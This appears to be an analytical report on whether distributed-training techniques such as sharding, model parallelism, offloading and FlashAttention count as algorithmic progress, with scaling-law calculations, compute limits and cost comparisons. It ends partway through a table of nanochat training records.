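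These experiments used fairly small models, and most ran on 256 chips or fewer. The team published the study in a journal in 2025 as *Efficient Hardware Scaling and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Training of Language Models*.

### How far more chips can help

Engineers may have kept utilization steady by constant effort. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) estimates how long they can continue, using a mathematical model of distributed training. The model limits each run to three months, and a program searches for the best combination of data, tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism at each scale.

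The difficulty comes from cutting the work into smaller pieces. Multiplying two square matrices of width d takes about 2d³ FLOP, but the chip only has to read and write about 3d² numbers. Halving d cuts the arithmetic to an eighth and the data movement to a quarter. With small enough pieces, the chip spends more time moving numbers than multiplying them. Traffic between chips also matters more as the pieces shrink, for similar reasons.

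Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that for dense models on H100s, utilization drops below 80% of what a single chip can sustain once a training run reaches around 2 × 10^28 FLOP. The threshold is slightly higher for A100s, at 3 × 10^28, because their connections are faster relative to their arithmetic. Past this point, adding chips still speeds up a run, but each additional chip helps less. If utilization falls with the cube root of the number of chips, which is typical when connections are the bottleneck, eight times as many chips do only four times as much work in the same time.

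A harder limit comes from latency, the minimum time that any operation or message takes, however small. A model with N parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter in batches of B tokens, needs 20N/B training steps. Each step has to go through the model's L layers in order, forward and backward, with two matrix multiplications per layer in each direction. If each of these takes at least a time t_latency, the whole run takes at least

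(20N/B) × 4L × t_latency.

Epoch AI gives an example with batches of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and a latency of 9 microseconds. The largest model anyone could train in three months would then have about 400 trillion parameters, which corresponds to roughly 2 × 10^31 FLOP. Adding chips would not raise this limit, because the steps have to run in sequence.

These thresholds are uncertain by orders of magnitude. The compute at which utilization falls depends on the square of the batch size divided by the number of layers, so doubling the batch size raises it fourfold. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that the largest useful batch grows slowly with the size of a run. A study published a few days before theirs found faster growth. According to Epoch AI, utilization under that study's formula would not fall until about 3 × 10^30 FLOP. The fastest growth that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph considered,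 based on work at DeepSeek, raises the threshold to 3 × 10^33 FLOP, which they call rather optimistic.

Better hardware connections could also help, but they expect these to add no more than two orders of magnitude. Larger gains would have to come from learning methods that tolerate bigger batches or from models with fewer, wider layers. A new optimizer that made very large batches useful, without reducing the FLOP needed, would have a compute-equivalent gain of 1, as sharding does. Its benefit would appear in the accounts as more chips, even though an optimizer is an algorithm.

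Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and estimates that training compute grows roughly 5 times a year. At that rate, the largest runs would reach the lower threshold of 2 × 10^28 FLOP a little over two years after Grok 4. If the more favorable batch sizes are right, money will probably limit training runs first. At September 2024 chip rental prices, a run of 10^30 FLOP would cost more than a trillion dollars.

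## Can the ability to train a larger model be expressed as an efficiency multiplier?

A developer without sharding or model parallelism can still train a small model for longer. One way to quantify the benefit of these techniques is therefore to calculate how much compute a model small enough for one chip would need to reach the same loss as a large model.

### An illustration: models capped at 1.4 billion parameters

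The calculation uses the scaling law L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, which Ho and colleagues started from. DeepMind researchers fitted its constants in 2022, in the study that produced their Chinchilla model.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the published constants fitted the data poorly. The causes were rounding and a fitting program that had stopped too early. They recovered 240 data points from one of the study's charts and fitted the formula again:

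L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

The middle term is the loss that comes from having a limited number of parameters, and the last is the loss from having a limited number of tokens. Since compute is about 6ND, a developer with a fixed budget has to trade one against the other. The loss is lowest when

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

With these constants, G is about 0.12 and the exponent is about 0.51, so the best model size grows roughly as the square root of compute.

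Now suppose that nobody can train a model with more than 1.4 billion parameters, the point at which ordinary data parallelism ran out of memory on 32 GB chips. A model of that size is the best choice for a run of about 2.6 × 10^20 FLOP. For smaller runs the best model is below the cap, so the cap costs nothing. For larger runs, the capped developer can only add tokens. To match a loss of L*, the capped model needs

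D = (B / (L* − E − A/N^α))^(1/β).

At 1.4 billion parameters, A/N^α is 0.318. However many tokens the model trains on, its loss stays above 1.817 + 0.318 = 2.135.

With 10^21 FLOP and no cap on model size, the best model has 2.8 billion parameters, trains on 60 billion tokens and reaches a loss of 2.306. To match that loss, a model capped at 1.4 billion parameters must reduce its data term to 2.306 − 2.135 = 0.171, which takes 149 billion tokens. Its training then uses 6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (1.49 × 10^11) = 1.25 × 10^21 FLOP, 1.25 times as much compute as the uncapped run.

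| Compute without the cap (FLOP) | Best model size without the cap | Loss | Tokens the capped model needs | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 × 10^20 | 1.4 billion | 2.437 | 31 billion | 1 |
| 10^21 | 2.8 billion | 2.306 | 149 billion | 1.25 |
| 5 × 10^21 | 6.3 billion | 2.184 | 4.6 trillion | about 8 |
| 10^22 | 9.0 billion | 2.141 | 1.3 quadrillion | about 1,000 |
| above 1.1 × 10^22 | above 9.6 billion | below 2.135 | no number is enough | no finite value |

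The multiplier is 1 for small runs and becomes infinite at a finite loss, so no single number describes it. Close to that loss, even the multiplier for a particular run means little, because it rises from about 180 at 9 × 10^21 FLOP to about 1,000 for a run only 11% larger. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 28 times the compute at which the multiplier becomes infinite.

A higher cap moves the curve to larger runs without changing its shape, so with these constants the multiplier always becomes infinite at about 42 times the compute at which the cap starts to matter. If the cap is 13 billion parameters, which ZeRO reached without splitting the model's calculations, there is no penalty up to about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and the multiplier becomes infinite near 9 × 10^23 FLOP. For a compute-optimal run with GPT-3's budget, raising the cap from 1.4 billion to 13 billion parameters would reduce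 the multiplier from infinity to about 5.

The result also depends on which developer's compute one starts from. The definition Gundlach and colleagues use makes the gain a function of how much compute the old method uses. A capped developer who uses 10^25 FLOP gets a model that an uncapped one could train with about 10^22, a gain of about 1,000. At 10^26 FLOP the gain is about 9,000, and it continues to rise because nearly all the extra compute is wasted. Measured this way, the gain is always finite, but it never covers losses below 2.135. Gundlach and colleagues mention as an edge case that if a method's performance levels off, the gain may be undefined at some thresholds, where the old method would informally need "infinite" compute.

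### How much the numbers depend on the assumptions

The example assumes an unlimited supply of new text. The 1.3 quadrillion tokens in the table are more than 60 times the 20 trillion that Nvidia used for Nemotron 3 Ultra. A capped developer who ran out would reach the limit sooner.

It also extrapolates a single fitted law far beyond the range of the data. DeepMind's models had between 70 million and about 16 billion parameters and were trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Of the runs with models larger than the cap, only the one at 10^21 FLOP has a capped counterpart within those ranges.

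The multiplier also depends heavily on the constants. With DeepMind's own unrounded constants, the multiplier at 10^22 FLOP is about 4 instead of about 1,000, and the limit moves to about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Other formulas would give different numbers. *Skaling* (2026) tests one that mostly makes smaller errors than the Chinchilla formula when predicting runs beyond those used for the fit.

The divergence is more robust than any of the values because it follows from any law in which a model of fixed size has a minimum loss that a larger model can beat. Under both sets of constants, GPT-3's compute is well past the limit for a model with 1.4 billion parameters.

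### The cap is never completely hard

The remaining assumption, that no model larger than 1.4 billion parameters can be trained at all, is the weakest. A server also has memory outside its AI chips, which is slower but cheaper and larger. The ZeRO paper acknowledges that moving the model state to the memory of the server's main processor (CPU) is a "trivial" solution for anyone who doesn't care about efficiency. In earlier work that the paper cites, such transfers took up to half of the training time.

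Within about a year, some of the same researchers had made this much less wasteful. In *ZeRO-Offload*, Ren, Rajbhandari and colleagues (2021) trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on a single V100. Their software keeps the 16-bit parameters on the chip, which takes 26 GB for a model of that size, and moves the gradients and optimizer values to CPU memory. The CPU also updates the parameters, and it can keep up because an update takes a few operations per parameter, while the forward and backward passes take a few per parameter for every token in the batch. A 10-billion-parameter model ran at 40 trillion FLOP/s, compared with 30 trillion for the 1.4-billion-parameter model that fits without offloading, so removing the cap didn't slow the chip down at this size.

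Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026) go further in *MegaTrain*, keeping the entire model state in CPU memory and sending parameters to the chip one layer at a time. Each layer is transferred while the chip computes the one before it. They trained models of up to 120 billion parameters on one Nvidia H200 chip in a server with 1.5 terabytes of CPU memory. Their method needs 12 bytes per parameter, so a model of that size takes up 1.44 terabytes, and CPU memory is now the limit. *Horizon-LM* (2026), which describes a system with the same basic design, reaches the same conclusion.

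Offloading weakens the case for an infinite multiplier, but offloading software is a systems advance too. How much the cap constrains a developer depends on how good that software is. In one test by Yuan and colleagues, with a 14-billion-parameter model on a single A100, an offloading version of ZeRO ran at 10 trillion FLOP/s and their own system ran at 122 trillion. If the capped developer can use the best offloading methods, the comparison measures the value of sharding and model parallelism relative to other systems work, rather than to no systems work at all.

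### When "impossible" means "too slow"

Even if memory were no obstacle, a large model would take far too long to train on one chip. Narayanan and colleagues estimated that GPT-3 would take about 288 years on a single V100, with parameters swapped in and out of CPU memory. This is less than the 400 years given earlier because they assumed a higher speed, about 35 trillion useful FLOP/s.

With a deadline, the impossibility turns into a finite number. If one chip needs 288 years, training would have to become 288 times as efficient for that chip to finish in one year. To finish in 34 days, the time that Narayanan and colleagues estimated for 1,024 A100s, it would have to become about 3,100 times as efficient. For a developer willing to wait 288 years, the multiplier is 1. In general it is

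time on the old system / deadline,

whenever the old system would miss the deadline.

But a single chip is an unfairly weak baseline. Data parallelism doesn't require sharding if every chip has access to a full copy of the model state in CPU memory. With one text per chip, GPT-3's batch could have been split across about 1,500 chips, which would cut the training time from 288 years to about 70 days. This is a best case because it ignores the time needed to move parameters and average gradients. Each chip would also need about 2.8 terabytes of CPU memory. Compared with this baseline, a 34-day deadline gives a multiplier of about 2 instead of 3,100, so the multiplier depends as much on what the developer could otherwise have done as on the deadline.

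The answer is very different if the budget has no deadline. A single V100 running for 288 years uses about 2.5 million chip-hours, while GPT-3's actual run used 3.6 million. By this measure, model parallelism made training more expensive. The difference arises only because the 288-year estimate assumes a higher speed per chip, but it illustrates that the benefit of splitting a run across thousands of chips is mostly that it finishes sooner. Cost figures can reflect that benefit only if they include a deadline.

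The same dependence on deadlines appears in tests on real clusters. Narayanan and colleagues estimated how long a 530-billion-parameter model would take to train on 300 billion tokens with full sharding alone, and with their combination of tensor, pipeline and data parallelism. Multiplying the number of chips by the number of days gives the cost of meeting each deadline with the layouts they tested:

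| Deadline | Full sharding alone | Combined parallelism | Ratio of costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 169 days | 108,000 chip-days | 87,000 chip-days | 1.2 |
| 137 days | 153,000 chip-days | 90,000 chip-days | 1.7 |
| 80 days | not reached in any test | 90,000 chip-days | no finite value |

With full sharding, doubling the number of chips from 1,120 to 2,240 made the run slightly slower, at 140 days instead of 137. Spending more on chips wouldn't have made it faster, at least with the same batch size and without adding tensor parallelism. So even if being unable to train a model is converted into extra time and money, the efficiency multiplier can still be infinite when the deadline is short enough.

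Long training times still limit the uses of offloading. Yuan and colleagues reached just over 250 trillion FLOP/s with a 32-billion-parameter model on one Nvidia GH200 chip. At that speed, training the model from scratch on 20 tokens per parameter would take about 16 years. They designed their system for fine-tuning and other post-training work, which needs much less compute.

### Comparison with gains that grow with scale

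Some improvements other than sharding also have multipliers that change with the size of a run. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026), from the research organization Forethought, distinguishes improvements that save the same factor at every scale from those whose factor varies with compute. Replacing LSTMs with transformers, which Gundlach and colleagues tested, gives a gain that grows with compute. Mixture-of-experts models may do the same. Forethought cites one study that estimates their gain over dense models at a factor of 7 for 10^22 FLOP and another that estimates it at a factor of 20 for 10^20 FLOP. Both studies find that the gain increases with compute, though they disagree on its size.

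So the lack of a single number doesn't by itself set sharding apart from accepted examples of algorithmic progress. One of those examples is nearly the reverse of the memory cap, because it corrected a recommendation that made models too large for their compute, while the cap keeps them too small. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most additional compute into larger models and relatively little into more data. DeepMind's 2022 study found that parameters and data should grow at the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a 3.7-fold gain to this switch, but that figure applies only to typical models of 2023. Their formula gives a multiplier close to 1 at 10^20 FLOP and about 18 at 10^24.

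A developer who follows the older rule trains too large a model on too few tokens, and a memory cap leads to the opposite error. Both waste compute by dividing it badly between parameters and data, and Gundlach and colleagues count that balance as part of the algorithm. Better advice about model size may count as algorithmic progress because it corrects the balance, and software that lets a developer follow the advice has a similar effect on the FLOP needed.

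Under the older rule, the model and the dataset both keep growing with compute, though in the wrong proportion. Training can therefore still reach any loss that the newer rule can reach, and the multiplier is finite at every scale. The cap, however, stops the model from growing, so some losses become unreachable.

The other difference is that the cap depends on the hardware. If the cap rises in proportion to memory, moving from 32 GB chips to 80 GB chips would raise it from 1.4 billion to 3.5 billion parameters, and the limit from 1.1 × 10^22 to about 7 × 10^22 FLOP. The same sharding software would then have a different multiplier for the same run. On a chip with unlimited memory, the multiplier would be 1 for every run. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, measured in FLOP, doesn't depend on the chip in this way.

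### Results that nobody had reached before

Hernandez and Brown discussed a related gap in their measure. They started from AlexNet, so they left out the progress that had made it possible. No earlier system had performed as well, so there was no earlier FLOP count to compare it with. They thought this missing progress was probably larger than the progress they had measured. They wrote that new capabilities might represent a gain of 100-fold or more, and that their figure of 44 could therefore be a severe underestimate.

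One of Hernandez and Brown's examples is DQN, a system that learned to play video games. Scaling it up until it played Go as well as AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo used. If the comparison goes back further, to brute-force search, the multiplier becomes astronomically large. They doubted that such numbers mean much and recommended looking at the whole curve of performance against compute instead of a single point on it.

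That advice suits the capped model well. Its curve follows the uncapped one up to 2.6 × 10^20 FLOP, then falls behind and flattens at a loss of 2.135. The two curves together contain all the information in the multipliers of 1.25, 8 and 1,000. They also show what no multiplier can express, which is that the capped model cannot reach a loss below 2.135 with any amount of compute.

But their argument only partly supports counting sharding. They had in mind FLOP reductions that are hard to observe because nobody would pay to run the old method. A scaled-up DQN would need more operations than AlphaGo on any chip, whereas GPT-3 would need about the same number with or without model parallelism, provided the developer had enough memory and time. Sharding and model parallelism save FLOP only when the alternative is a smaller model. They save years of training time, not FLOP, when the alternative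 is training the same model on fewer chips.

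## Are these techniques algorithms?

Computer scientists compare algorithms by how many operations they perform, but also by how much memory they need, how much data they move, and how many of their steps have to wait for earlier ones. An efficiency multiplier based on operation counts therefore can't settle whether sharding and model parallelism are algorithms. Those who would exclude them distinguish between devising a procedure and making it run well on a particular machine.

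### Depth, memory and communication

The simplest textbook model of a computer has one processor, and every operation takes one time step, including fetching a number from memory, so counting operations is enough to compare two algorithms. For machines with many processors, Blelloch and Maggs's textbook chapter *Parallel Algorithms* uses both an algorithm's work W, which is its total number of operations, and its depth D, which is the length of the longest chain of operations that depend on one another. The chapter defines the algorithm's parallelism as the ratio W/D.

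Blelloch and Maggs give the example of adding up a list. Adding 16 numbers with a running total takes 15 additions, each of which needs the previous result, so work and depth are both 15. Adding the numbers in pairs, then adding those sums in pairs, and so on also takes 15 additions, but only four rounds. They treat these as different algorithms, although the number of operations is the same.

By this standard alone, sharding and model parallelism are not new algorithms. They don't reduce the depth of a training run, because each batch still goes through the layers in order and each training step depends on the one before. They let more chips use the parallelism that the calculation already has. The answer changes if the model of the computer includes limited memory.

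*I/O Complexity* (Hong and Kung, 1981) describes a computer with a fast memory that holds S numbers and an unlimited slow memory. It represents a calculation as a network of operations, and running the calculation as a game played with pebbles on that network. A red pebble marks a result in fast memory, and a blue pebble marks a copy in slow memory. The player can compute a result once all its inputs have red pebbles, copy results between the memories, or remove pebbles to free space. A run is measured by the number of copies it makes. In this game, activation checkpointing removes a pebble from an activation and recomputes the activation later, while offloading swaps a red pebble for a blue one. Both techniques change the sequence of moves but not the network of operations.

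Hong and Kung proved that multiplying two n × n matrices in the ordinary way takes at least on the order of n³/√S transfers between slow and fast memory, whatever the order of the operations, where S is how many numbers the fast memory can hold. A simple program that fetches a row and a column for every number in the result makes about 2n³ transfers. If the fast memory has room for three b × b blocks, a program can work block by block and use each number b times per fetch, which cuts the transfers to about 2n³/b. With room for 30,000 numbers, b is 100, so the program does the same multiplications with a hundredth of the transfers.

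In *Minimizing Communication in Linear Algebra* (2009), Ballard, Demmel and colleagues write, "Algorithms have two kinds of costs: arithmetic and communication." They extended an earlier lower bound on communication to most standard matrix calculations and to machines with many processors. They also describe algorithms that communicate less by storing several copies of the matrices on different processors. Full sharding makes the opposite trade, removing the copies of the model state but increasing traffic by half. The usual way of splitting a transformer layer, like their algorithms, reduces communication. It cuts one matrix by columns and the next by rows, which saves a round of communication and leaves the multiplications unchanged.

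Research on progress in other kinds of software often measures time instead of operations. Ho and colleagues cite a study of SAT solvers, which are programs that solve a type of logic puzzle. Solvers from 2019 running on hardware from around 1999 solved about as many problems as solvers from the early 2000s running on modern hardware, which suggested that algorithms had contributed as much as hardware. A test like this would capture gains from better use of memory as well as from fewer operations.

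### FlashAttention as a test case

For a text of N tokens, attention produces an N × N table of scores. Standard software writes this table to the chip's main memory, reads it back to turn the scores into weights, and then reads the weights to compute the output. An A100's main memory transfers 1.5 to 2 terabytes per second. The small memories beside its arithmetic circuits transfer around 19 terabytes per second, but each holds only 192 kilobytes.

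Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, avoid storing the table. Their software loads a block of inputs into the small memory, computes the scores for that block, adds the block's contribution to the output, and moves on. The difficulty is that each weight depends on every score in its row:

weight of score xᵢ = e^(xᵢ) / (e^(x₁) + e^(x₂) + … + e^(x_N)).

The software therefore keeps the largest score so far, m, and a running sum of e^(x − m) over the scores x. Suppose the first block contains the scores 1 and 2, and the next contains 3. After the first block, m is 2 and the sum is e^(−1) + 1 ≈ 1.37. The new block raises m to 3, so the software multiplies the old sum by e^(−1) and adds 1, which gives 1.50. Computing the sum from all three scores at once gives the same number.

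In the backward pass, the software recomputes the scores instead of reading them from main memory. Dao and colleagues measured both passes with the settings of a medium-sized GPT-2 on an A100:

| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 66.6 billion FLOP | 75.2 billion FLOP |
| Data read and written in main memory | 40.3 GB | 4.4 GB |
| Time | 41.7 milliseconds | 7.3 milliseconds |

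FlashAttention does 13% more arithmetic and finishes 5.7 times as fast. Counting executed FLOP, it is a small step backward.

Dao and colleagues nevertheless call FlashAttention an algorithm and analyze it as one. If d is the width of an attention head and M the size of the fast memory, FlashAttention needs on the order of N²d²/M transfers, compared with Nd + N² for the standard method. They also prove that no exact method can do fundamentally better across all sizes of fast memory. Later papers such as *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) and *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) also call it an algorithm.

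FlashAttention also lets transformers handle longer sequences, because its memory use grows in proportion to the sequence length instead of the square of that length. Dao and colleagues used it to train the first transformer to do better than chance on Path-X, a test with sequences of 16,000 tokens.

If FlashAttention counts as an algorithm even though it saves no operations, sharding can't be excluded just because it saves none. Mathematical novelty doesn't clearly separate the two either, since Dao and colleagues say they combined two well-established techniques, working in blocks and recomputing.

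### Performance engineering

The best-known argument for a separate category comes from *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* (Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues, *Science*, 2020), which divides the ways to make computers faster once transistors stop shrinking into software, algorithms and hardware. The software category covers what the paper calls performance engineering. Mytton's *Paper notes* summarizes the main example, a four-line matrix multiplication written in Python. Rewriting it in C made it 47 times as fast. Parallel loops, instructions that handle several numbers at once, and features specific to Intel processors brought the total speedup to 62,806 times. These changes make the machine do the same multiplications faster, and it seems natural to put model parallelism in the same category.

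The boundary between software and algorithms is blurry, though. *If transistors can't get smaller, then software developers have to get smarter*, a summary of the work by the researchers' laboratory, MIT CSAIL, lists parallelizing code under software and tailoring algorithms to modern hardware under algorithms. Splitting a transformer layer so that chips communicate less fits both descriptions. Thompson also co-wrote the study by Ho and colleagues, whose introduction counts software frameworks as algorithmic improvements. Even if sharding belongs under software, Leiserson and colleagues' scheme separates software from hardware, so it doesn't support accounts that count the benefits of sharding as more chips.

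### Byrnes's ceiling

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes separates "optimizations" such as parallelization from better learning algorithms because the optimizations are specific to one hardware configuration and training setup, and because their gains have an upper limit.

Higher utilization and lower precision can speed up a single chip by only a fairly limited amount. A run at 40% utilization can become at most 2.5 times faster by using the chip fully. If halving the number of bits doubles a chip's speed, going from 16 bits to 1 would add at most a factor of 16. Together these give a factor of 40, but the real limit is much lower because models learn poorly with so few bits. At the 4x a year that Amodei suggests for algorithmic progress, even a factor of 40 would be used up in less than three years.

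This is a good argument against expecting optimizations to sustain exponential growth on fixed hardware, but a weaker one about what counts as an algorithm, because many algorithms can only be improved up to a limit. Hong and Kung's lower bound is one such limit, and Ballard and colleagues call algorithms that reach such bounds optimal.

Parallelism also lets the number of chips in a run keep growing, which Byrnes's limits don't cover. That number rose 2,000-fold between the first transformer and Llama 3.1, an increase that no improvement on a single chip could have matched. The limits on this growth are further away. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated two of them, at about 40 times the compute of Grok 4 for utilization and 40,000 times for latency, though both estimates are very uncertain. The latency limit depends on model depth.

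So there is probably still room to add chips, but this doesn't refute Byrnes, who is concerned with efficiency. Even with perfect parallel software, 2,000 times as many chips do 2,000 times as much work at 2,000 times the cost per hour. The software lets a developer spend that money on one run without wasting it and finish the run sooner, but it doesn't make each operation cheaper. Larger clusters also need further work on the software to keep each chip as productive, as the experiments at Meta showed.

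### Four tests

People have different reasons for calling something algorithmic progress, and four questions help to separate them. The first is whether the technique leaves the trained model unchanged, which matters to people who want to measure learning. The second and third are whether it is independent of particular hardware and whether its gain lasts when the hardware changes, which help to distinguish a general method from tuning. The fourth is whether others can copy it cheaply, which matters because ideas can spread through the whole field, while every developer has to pay for its own chips.

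The answers below are judgments based on the evidence in this and earlier sections, with FlashAttention included for comparison.

| Technique | Same trained model? | Independent of particular hardware? | Gain lasts when hardware changes? | Cheap to copy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharding | Yes, apart from rounding | Yes | Yes, while the model state exceeds one chip's memory | Yes |
| Tensor parallelism | Yes, apart from rounding | Partly, as it needs fast links | Partly | Mostly |
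| Pipeline parallelism | Yes, unless updates are stale | Mostly | Partly, as chips with more memory need fewer stages | Mostly |
| Activation checkpointing | Yes | Yes | Yes, while activations strain memory | Yes |
| Mixed precision | No, though the difference is often small | No | Partly | Partly |
| FlashAttention | Yes, apart from rounding | The method is, the code isn't | Yes for the method, partly for the code | Yes |

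Sharding and checkpointing do well on every test of generality, but they don't change what the model learns. This makes them good examples of algorithms in the computer scientist's sense, but not of improvements to learning algorithms.

Whether a technique is specific to certain hardware depends on how broadly one describes it. FlashAttention-2 used only 35% of an H100's peak speed. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) redesigned it for that generation of chips and reached 75%, with a speedup of 1.5 to 2 times. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, doubled the speed of matrix multiplication but didn't speed up the circuits that compute exponentials by as much. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), FlashAttention-4 therefore replaces the chip's built-in exponential function with a polynomial approximation.

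*Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) replaces the running maximum described above with a fixed value in one common case, which avoids the repeated rescaling. Together with other changes, this made the software 7.3% faster on average than the fourth version. Engineers have had to rewrite the code for each generation of chips, but every version still works in blocks.

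In computer science, a technique can depend on particular hardware and still be an algorithm. Blelloch and Maggs note that a method designed for one network of processors may perform poorly on another, and that a new machine may require a new method "from scratch", but they call both methods algorithms.

Copying a technique often takes very little effort once someone has put it into a public library. Dao and colleagues published their code, and Byrnes mentions a small training project that became 9% faster just from switching to a newer version of PyTorch, a widely used software library. Parallel layouts are harder to copy because the best one depends on the model and the cluster. The 2.7-fold speedup for A.X K1 came from rearranging the layout for that run, and another developer would have to search for the best layout for their own.

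Mixed precision is the hardest of these techniques to classify. It changes the trained model, as a new optimizer would, but usually for the worse, and most of its speedup depends on special circuits. It also combines hardware (the circuits), numerical methods that work with more than one number format (master weights and random rounding), and other software that makes sense only on one kind of chip.

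*FLAMIA* (2026) describes a chip-specific design for attention on Blackwell. The chip's instructions for short number formats require numbers that share a scale factor to lie along the direction in which the chip adds up products. In attention training, each matrix is used in two matrix multiplications that add along different directions, so software generally has to keep two converted versions of it. *FLAMIA* instead shares one scale factor across 32 consecutive tokens and the full width of an attention head, which suits both directions. The procedure is clever, but there would be little reason to use it on a chip without that rule.

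A single label for mixed precision hides these differences. It is also difficult to measure how much the circuits and the numerical safeguards each contribute, because fast and stable 4-bit training needs both.

### Disagreements about words and about facts

Some of the dispute is only about words. People who accept every measurement of ZeRO can still disagree about whether it is an algorithm. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* treats it as one by including it in its catalog, but someone else could reserve the term for changes that improve learning per FLOP, in line with the definition Gundlach and colleagues use. An experiment couldn't show that either is wrong, or settle whether a new order of the same operations is a new algorithm or a new implementation of an old one. Computer science allows both descriptions of the reordering, depending on whether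 its model of the machine includes memory.

Other disagreements are about facts, including how many chips can work together before utilization falls, how much 4-bit training harms a large model, and how quickly competitors adopt a better layout. Another is how much of a gain lasts when the hardware changes, on which there is little evidence. The FlashAttention results show how much engineers gained by redesigning the software for the H100, but measuring how much of the original advantage lasted would require comparing the old version with standard attention on that chip.

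## What would an account that includes systems advances record?

An analyst who wants to include systems advances can replace FLOP with the hardware, money or time that a fixed result requires, or with the largest training run that chips and software can support together. All of these measures reflect at least some systems work, but they also reflect changes unrelated to algorithms.

| What the account measures | How systems advances appear | What else it includes |
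|---|---|---|
| FLOP for a fixed result | Hardly at all | Better data, unless the test holds data constant |
| Chip-hours for a fixed result, adjusted for peak speed | As higher utilization or lower precision | Other features of the chip, such as faster connections |
| Dollars for a fixed result | As fewer chip-hours | Chip and cloud prices |
| Time for a fixed result on fixed hardware | As a faster run | Better learning algorithms, tuning for one machine |
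| Largest run at a set utilization | As more chips or a larger model | Chip memory, connections, batch size |

### Hardware requirements

The smallest change would keep the compute-equivalent gain but measure compute in hardware time. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) estimates compute-equivalent gains for a series of innovations and lists FlashAttention among the important ones. FlashAttention performs slightly more operations than standard attention, so its gain can exceed 1 only if "compute" means something other than executed FLOP.

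About four years after GPT-3's training run, an analyst used both units in a forum post to estimate what OpenAI would by then need for a model of the same quality. The analyst treats effective compute as the product of six factors, which can be grouped in two ways:

(chips × speed × duration × hardware efficiency) × (algorithmic efficiency × data quality)

(chips × speed × duration) × (hardware efficiency × algorithmic efficiency × data quality)

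Hardware efficiency covers utilization and number formats. In the first grouping, it is part of training compute, as it is when compute is calculated from chips, speed and time. The second grouping moves it into the efficiency gain, leaving only hardware in the first bracket. Hardware is measured in chip-hours weighted by peak 16-bit speed, so an hour on an H100 counts as 7.9 hours on a V100.

The analyst chose a probability distribution for each gain, drew values from all of them many times and multiplied each set of draws:

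| Source of the gain since GPT-3 | Median factor | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes to the transformer and its training | 2.5 | 1.25 to 6 |
| Mixture-of-experts | 2.5 | 1.25 to 5 |
| Unpublished innovations | 3.5 | 1.5 to 13 |
| Better balance of parameters and data | 3.0 | 1.5 to 4.5 |
| Better data | 2.2 | 1 to 6 |
| Hardware efficiency | 2.5 | 1.7 to 3.3 |

The ranges are 80% intervals, except for mixture-of-experts, which has a 90% interval. In the median result, OpenAI would need 170 times fewer FLOP and 413 times less hardware. Spread evenly over four years, those are gains of about 3.6 times a year in FLOP and 4.5 times a year in hardware. On a logarithmic scale, hardware efficiency accounts for about 15% of the 413-fold reduction.

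These estimates are informed guesses. The analyst had no practical experience of training models, and the largest factor covers innovations that no outsider could observe. The simulation gave a 27% chance that the hardware gain exceeded 1,000. The hardware term is the best supported of the six, because GPT-3 started at about 20% utilization and later runs reached 40% or more.

For comparison, the post cites an interactive model by Epoch AI, whose default settings had algorithmic efficiency growing by a factor of 2.3 a year and hardware efficiency by a factor of 1.35. Over four years, this comes to 28 times fewer FLOP and 93 times less hardware. The two sources imply similar gains in hardware efficiency (2.5 and 3.3 times), but their FLOP estimates differ by a factor of six, partly because Epoch AI's model had no separate term for data.

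If chips are weighted by their 16-bit speed, the whole speedup from training in 8 bits counts as efficiency, although most of it comes from the chip's 8-bit circuits.

### Dollars for a fixed result

Hernandez and Brown acknowledged that institutions eventually care about training costs in dollars. They compared their tenfold fall in FLOP with a 184-fold fall in cost from DAWNBench, a contest to train models quickly and cheaply. In that contest, the cost of matching ResNet-50, an image classifier with 92.9% top-five accuracy on ImageNet, fell from $2,323 to $12.60.

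Dividing 184 by 10 seems to leave a factor of 18 for everything except algorithms, but the two numbers cover different periods. Hernandez and Brown write that the cost fell in less than a year. They also report that FLOP efficiency at this accuracy improved about as fast as it did for AlexNet, where it doubled every 16 months. At that rate, a tenfold gain takes more than four years. (They date the $12.60 run to September 2017, which is probably a misprint for 2018, since the contest was only announced in late 2017.)

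The factor of 18 would also combine several causes. Hernandez and Brown list better algorithms, better chips, cheaper cloud computing and higher utilization as the components of a dollar figure. They considered the last two large enough to be worth measuring, but the contest results don't separate them.

Nanochat made a similar saving, matching GPT-2 for about 1/600 of the original cost. According to *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* (Karpathy, 2026), OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 Google TPU v3 chips for 168 hours, at $8 an hour per chip, while nanochat took about three hours on an eight-H100 server that cost $24 an hour.

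Nanochat slightly exceeded GPT-2's score on CORE, a combination of 22 tests. Karpathy credits the saving to hardware, software, algorithms and data, but doesn't say how much each contributed. Byrnes splits it roughly in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, attributing a factor of 2.5 to systems optimizations.

According to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, the first run performed 4.33 × 10^19 FLOP in 10,949 seconds, or 494 trillion FLOP/s per chip. That is almost exactly half of an H100's 16-bit peak, so such optimizations could at most halve the cost at that precision by raising utilization.

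Later records show what each change added:

| Date in 2026 | Hours to match GPT-2 | Main change | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 29 | 3.04 | First record | |
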